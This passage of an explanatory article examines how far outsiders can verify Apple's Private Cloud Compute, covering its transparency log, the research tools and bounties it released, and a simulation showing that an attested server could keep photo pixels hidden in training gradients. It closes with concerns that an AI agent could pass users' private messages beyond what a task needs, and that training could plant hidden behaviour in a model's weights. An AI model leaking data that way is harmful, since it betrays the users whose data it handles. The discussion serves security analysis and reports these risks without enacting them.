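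The salt is probably not the main cause of this problem. A node receives the TGT with every request, and the TGT stays the same for days, so a dishonest node could group requests by TGT alone. The salt adds proof that a particular OTT came from that TGT. Apple's code uses this proof to catch people who mix tokens from different devices, but the experiment with borrowed tokens showed that PCC accepted their requests anyway. At the time of the tests, the salt slightly reduced users' privacy without giving Apple any visible protection.

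Dittmar and colleagues reported all their findings to Apple before they submitted the paper. Apple clarified its documentation but left the protocol and the checks unchanged. Leaving the abuse-control problems unfixed is largely Apple's own risk to take. Its inaction on the salt is harder to justify, because Apple could presumably have stopped sending the salt to nodes until it was ready to enforce the check.

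## What outsiders can check, and what the checks prove

The protections on a node depend on software that Apple writes and installs. Apple's fifth requirement, verifiable transparency, is meant to let outsiders check that software. It relies on the transparency log, a public list of software measurements. A user's device checks this list before it gives a node the key to a request. Apple can add releases to the log but can't edit it. In its 2024 design post, Apple promised to publish each release's software image, including the operating system, applications and other executable files. Researchers can check that the image matches the measurements in the log, then look for code that could leak data.

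Devices consult the log automatically for every request. Examining the image needs people who are willing and able to take the software apart.

The log makes it hard to hide a special release aimed at one person. Suppose a government ordered Apple to release software that copied a journalist's requests. The journalist's phone would reject it unless Apple added it to the log, where anyone could see that a new release existed. Such logs typically combine the fingerprints of all their entries into one value. If Apple later deleted the entry, that value would no longer be consistent with the one observers had saved.

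Apple could try to show the journalist's phone a different log from everyone else's, but it would have to prevent anyone from ever comparing the two. Dittmar and colleagues note that users can review the log data on their own devices. Target diffusion also makes it hard for Apple to steer the journalist's requests to a few special nodes, so the release would have to run widely and recognise the journalist from something in the text, such as a name. The code for that would be in the image Apple has promised to publish.

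However, Apple can wait up to 90 days after logging a release to publish it, or until the relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. A release logged on 1 January could therefore handle requests until the end of March before outsiders saw its code. Apple promised to publish every production release, even one it withdraws after a week. But if researchers found a leak in April, they couldn't recover data that had leaked in January.

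### First reactions

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, called the design "pretty extraordinary" the day after Apple announced it in June 2024. He was most impressed by the enforceable guarantees and the verifiable transparency. He compared the log to certificate transparency, the public logs that help expose wrongly issued website certificates. Rich Mogull (2024), a cloud security analyst, thought in *On TidBITS* that building for one specific purpose gave Apple more freedom in designing its controls.

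Trail of Bits called the conventional security design excellent, but warned that outside review would depend on what Apple, a "notoriously secretive" company, chose to release. It cited Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green, who had said it was unclear which parts of the machine-learning software Apple would let outsiders audit. Trail of Bits also expected attestation to give users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys behind it.

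### What Apple released in October 2024

Apple answered some of these doubts on 24 October 2024, when it gave everyone access to research materials it had previously shared with auditors and selected researchers. The materials included a Security Guide that explains how the components work and how the system should hold up under various attacks.

Apple also released source code for selected components under a limited-use licence:

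- CloudAttestation builds and checks the nodes' attestations.
- Thimble includes the program on the user's device that enforces the log check.
- splunkloggingd filters the logs that leave a node.
- srd_tools contains the research tools themselves.

These choices were useful. For example, Trail of Bits had wanted to know exactly what information the nodes' logs capture, and researchers could start looking for the answer in the splunkloggingd source code.

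The Virtual Research Environment (VRE) runs a node's software in a virtual machine on a Mac with Apple silicon and at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can use it to check the log's consistency, download and boot a release, send it requests, and modify or debug the software. Apple adapted the kernel and the startup process for the virtual machine, but says user-level programs run exactly as they do on a node. The VRE also includes a virtual Secure Enclave, which Apple had never offered researchers before.

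The VRE is a virtual machine, so it can't reproduce the physical servers or the network around them, and it runs demonstration models. Selmanaj still used it to find CVE-2026-20685, and Dittmar and colleagues report that other researchers have repurposed it to run a virtual iPhone.

Apple also began offering rewards for flaws in PCC:

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
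| Remote attack that runs arbitrary code with any permissions | $1,000,000 |
| Remote attack that exposes request data, or sensitive information about requests, outside the trust boundary | $250,000 |
| Attack from a privileged network position that exposes request data or other sensitive user information outside the trust boundary | $150,000 |
| Attack from a privileged network position that runs unattested code | $100,000 |
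| Accidental disclosure through a deployment or configuration error | $50,000 |

The reward for running unattested code is the most relevant to the log. An attacker who could run such code could make a node behave in ways that its attestation didn't reveal, and researchers couldn't detect this by examining the published image.

Apple still listed the same PCC reward amounts on its bounty page in early December 2026. It had called them comparable to its iOS rewards in 2024, but its highest iPhone reward is now $2 million, twice the PCC maximum.

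Researchers have less material for checking the nodes in Google's data centres. In June 2026 Apple promised to publish all the binaries (compiled programs) for these nodes, along with public research tools. It also promised access to live nodes in a research mode through the bounty programme, which would go further than the VRE by letting researchers test the real hardware. In July InfoQ reported that details of the research programme were still due later in the year.

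The tools don't appear to have arrived by early December. Apple's bounty page doesn't mention Google's servers, and its security research blog shows no sign of an announcement. The open-source host software may be easier to study, but researchers still depend heavily on Apple's descriptions for most of the rest.

### Reading programs without their source

Even on Apple's own nodes, the published software is hard to examine. Dittmar and colleagues object that Apple has released only part of the source code, and that nobody can match that part to the programs Apple ships. Matching them would require reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the source into a file identical to the developer's. Without reproducible builds, a researcher who finds no fault with the source of splunkloggingd can't be sure that the version on the nodes was built from it.

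The binaries also lack symbols, the names that programmers give to functions and variables. A function called "deleteRequest" would appear only as an address in memory, so a researcher would have to work out its purpose from the machine instructions.

These problems make inspection slow and difficult, but still possible. The log contains measurements of the compiled programs, so a researcher can skip the source and analyse the programs that the nodes attest to. Even reproducible builds wouldn't reveal everything, because some behaviour depends on settings, including whether a node enforces the signature on a token granting token.

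The models are even harder to check. Dittmar and colleagues gave PCC a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with five worked examples in each prompt, as Apple had done in 2024. The model scored noticeably lower than in Apple's published results. Different test settings or a slightly different model could explain the gap, but the researchers couldn't examine the model to find out.

Apple has nevertheless made more of its system public than some of its competitors have. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on a research project that aims to offer similar protections on commodity hardware, calls PCC the current state of the art. It describes Google's Private AI Compute as difficult to verify because the software is closed and there are no binaries to inspect, and it says Anthropic had published only a high-level overview of its approach.

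*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes grading systems like PCC by whether their reviewers are the company itself, outside specialists or the wider community. PCC's binaries are open to the wider community, but much of its source code is not.

### Why an approved release could still keep data

Full source code and reproducible builds would make inspection easier, but a phone could still determine only which release a node was running. Husain and Nguyen, computer scientists at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, argue in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (2026) that knowing the release can't establish whether the node keeps any data. They apply the argument to Apple Reference Image, a feature Apple described in September 2026.

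Apple Reference Image is meant to show that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The camera sensor signs its raw measurements, and the Secure Enclave adds a second signature. The measurements need colour reconstruction, correction and compression to become a normal, viewable picture. If the phone did this work, malicious software on it could alter the picture before the final signature. The phone therefore sends the complete raw photograph to PCC, which checks the signatures, produces a JPEG and obtains a final signature for it.

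The node has to read the pixels to do this. Apple says that the pixels are not exposed to Apple, but according to the privacy notice that Husain and Nguyen cite, PCC does send Apple sensor identifiers and selected photo metadata. Apple may keep some records, such as photo IDs, after the user turns the feature off, but the notice doesn't say that Apple keeps the pixels.

Husain and Nguyen want to know whether PCC's checks would rule that out. Their argument runs as follows:

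1. A device accepts any node that has a valid attestation and runs a release in the log.
2. A logged release has to read the user's data to do its job, so it could also compute something from that data and keep the result.
3. It could return exactly the same output as a release that keeps nothing.
4. Neither the device's acceptance nor the output therefore proves that the node kept nothing.

This point about attestation is sound but old. Husain and Nguyen trace it to a 2004 paper by Haldar, Chandra and Franz. Trail of Bits had similarly observed that querying a trained model can't prove that a person's data has been removed from it, so the proof has to come from the implementation.

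#### A simulation with 27 photographs

Husain and Nguyen built a small simulation to show that such a release could work. It used two servers on one machine in place of PCC nodes, and did not run on PCC or the VRE. The researchers put both servers' measurements in a simulated log. Both servers returned the same resized, re-encoded copy of each photograph. One kept nothing, while the other also ran one step of neural-network training on a 64 by 64 pixel version and saved part of the result.

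The simulated client accepted both servers for all 27 photographs, and the returned files were identical byte for byte. When the researchers removed the retaining server from the log, the client rejected it, so the check worked. Over five runs, the median response from the retaining server was at most about 2 milliseconds slower.

The saved data was a gradient, a list of the adjustments that training would make to the network. Each neuron in the network's first layer multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds the results to a constant called the bias. The adjustment to each weight equals the value of that weight's pixel multiplied by the adjustment to the bias. If the pixel is 0.8 and the bias adjustment is 0.5, the weight adjustment is 0.4. Anyone who has the gradient can divide 0.4 by 0.5 to recover the pixel's value.

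A 64 by 64 colour picture has 12,288 values, which take up about 48 KB at four bytes each. From a gradient of that size, Husain and Nguyen rebuilt every small picture almost perfectly, with an error of at most 0.00000006 per pixel. The method requires a gradient from a single photograph and a network with this simple kind of first layer. It recovers only the small version of the photograph, although the researchers could also rebuild full-size images by storing far larger gradients.

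The argument would hold without the gradient, since a dishonest server could save a small copy of the picture. But the gradient example shows that a company could delete every photograph, keep only what looked like training statistics and still have the pictures. Husain and Nguyen don't claim that Apple does this, and their simulation isn't evidence of misconduct.

### How far inspection answers the argument

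In the simulation, the researchers approved the dishonest release themselves and nobody inspected it. Apple, however, would have to publish such a release, and anyone who found the code that kept the data could use the log to prove that Apple had approved it. The scandal would probably harm Apple far more than the data would benefit it, so the likelihood of exposure gives Apple a strong reason not to try.

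A PCC node would also make the cheating harder. The retaining server in the simulation wrote its gradients to disk, but on an Apple node the next reboot would make those files unreadable, and only approved logs and measurements may leave the node. A release designed to keep gradients secretly would therefore need a way to send them out. Inspectors could concentrate on the ways data can leave the node, which is much easier than checking every calculation it performs on a photograph. Sending out 48 KB per picture would also look odd in records that should contain mostly timings and counts, although a careful attacker could keep less data or send it slowly.

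This reply is strong when the concern is Apple as a company, at least for large-scale copying over a long time. It is weaker when the concern is a rogue employee or an intruder who slips code into a release, because that person may not care about Apple's reputation, and the publication delay could give them weeks to collect data. Husain and Nguyen describe the delay as applying to some releases under specified circumstances.

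Inspectors also have to recognise what they find. Someone who wanted to secretly redirect a node's logs could plant a mistake like the one in darwin-init and later call it an accident. Apple's bounties reward people for finding flaws but don't ensure that anybody examines each release thoroughly.

Code also determines only part of a node's behavior. Husain and Nguyen argue that reviewers need to examine model weights, configuration and the tools a model can call. Training can make a model respond differently to certain inputs without any suspicious line of code. The weights can't open a network connection by themselves, but in an AI agent, the model's output determines which tools run and what information they receive.

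Green raised a related concern on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, in June 2026. He found Apple's account of the Google extension "just a bit vague", but thought the system was probably good enough to prevent Apple and Google from accessing users' data. He worried more about agents that act on a user's behalf. An agent arranging a business dinner might read the guests' private messages and pass far more of them to a search engine than the task required. Green thought the difference between a helpful agent and one that serves advertisers or a government was mostly the prompt and perhaps a little extra training.

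A reader replied under the post that Apple's agents have no access to the public internet, but gave no source. If the agents do gain that access, inspectors could check the node's code and still miss a leak, because the harmful instruction might be in the prompt or the model.

Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple prohibit the photo software from keeping gradients or other unnecessary data derived from the photos. They would give it only temporary memory and turn off permanent storage and outgoing connections, except where the work required them and an independent auditor had checked them. These limits seem practical for software that only develops photographs, but they would be much harder to apply to an agent that needs to remember a conversation and call other tools. For both, Apple could make inspection more useful by publishing each software image before any node runs it, so that researchers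 had a chance to find a leak before it exposed anyone's data.
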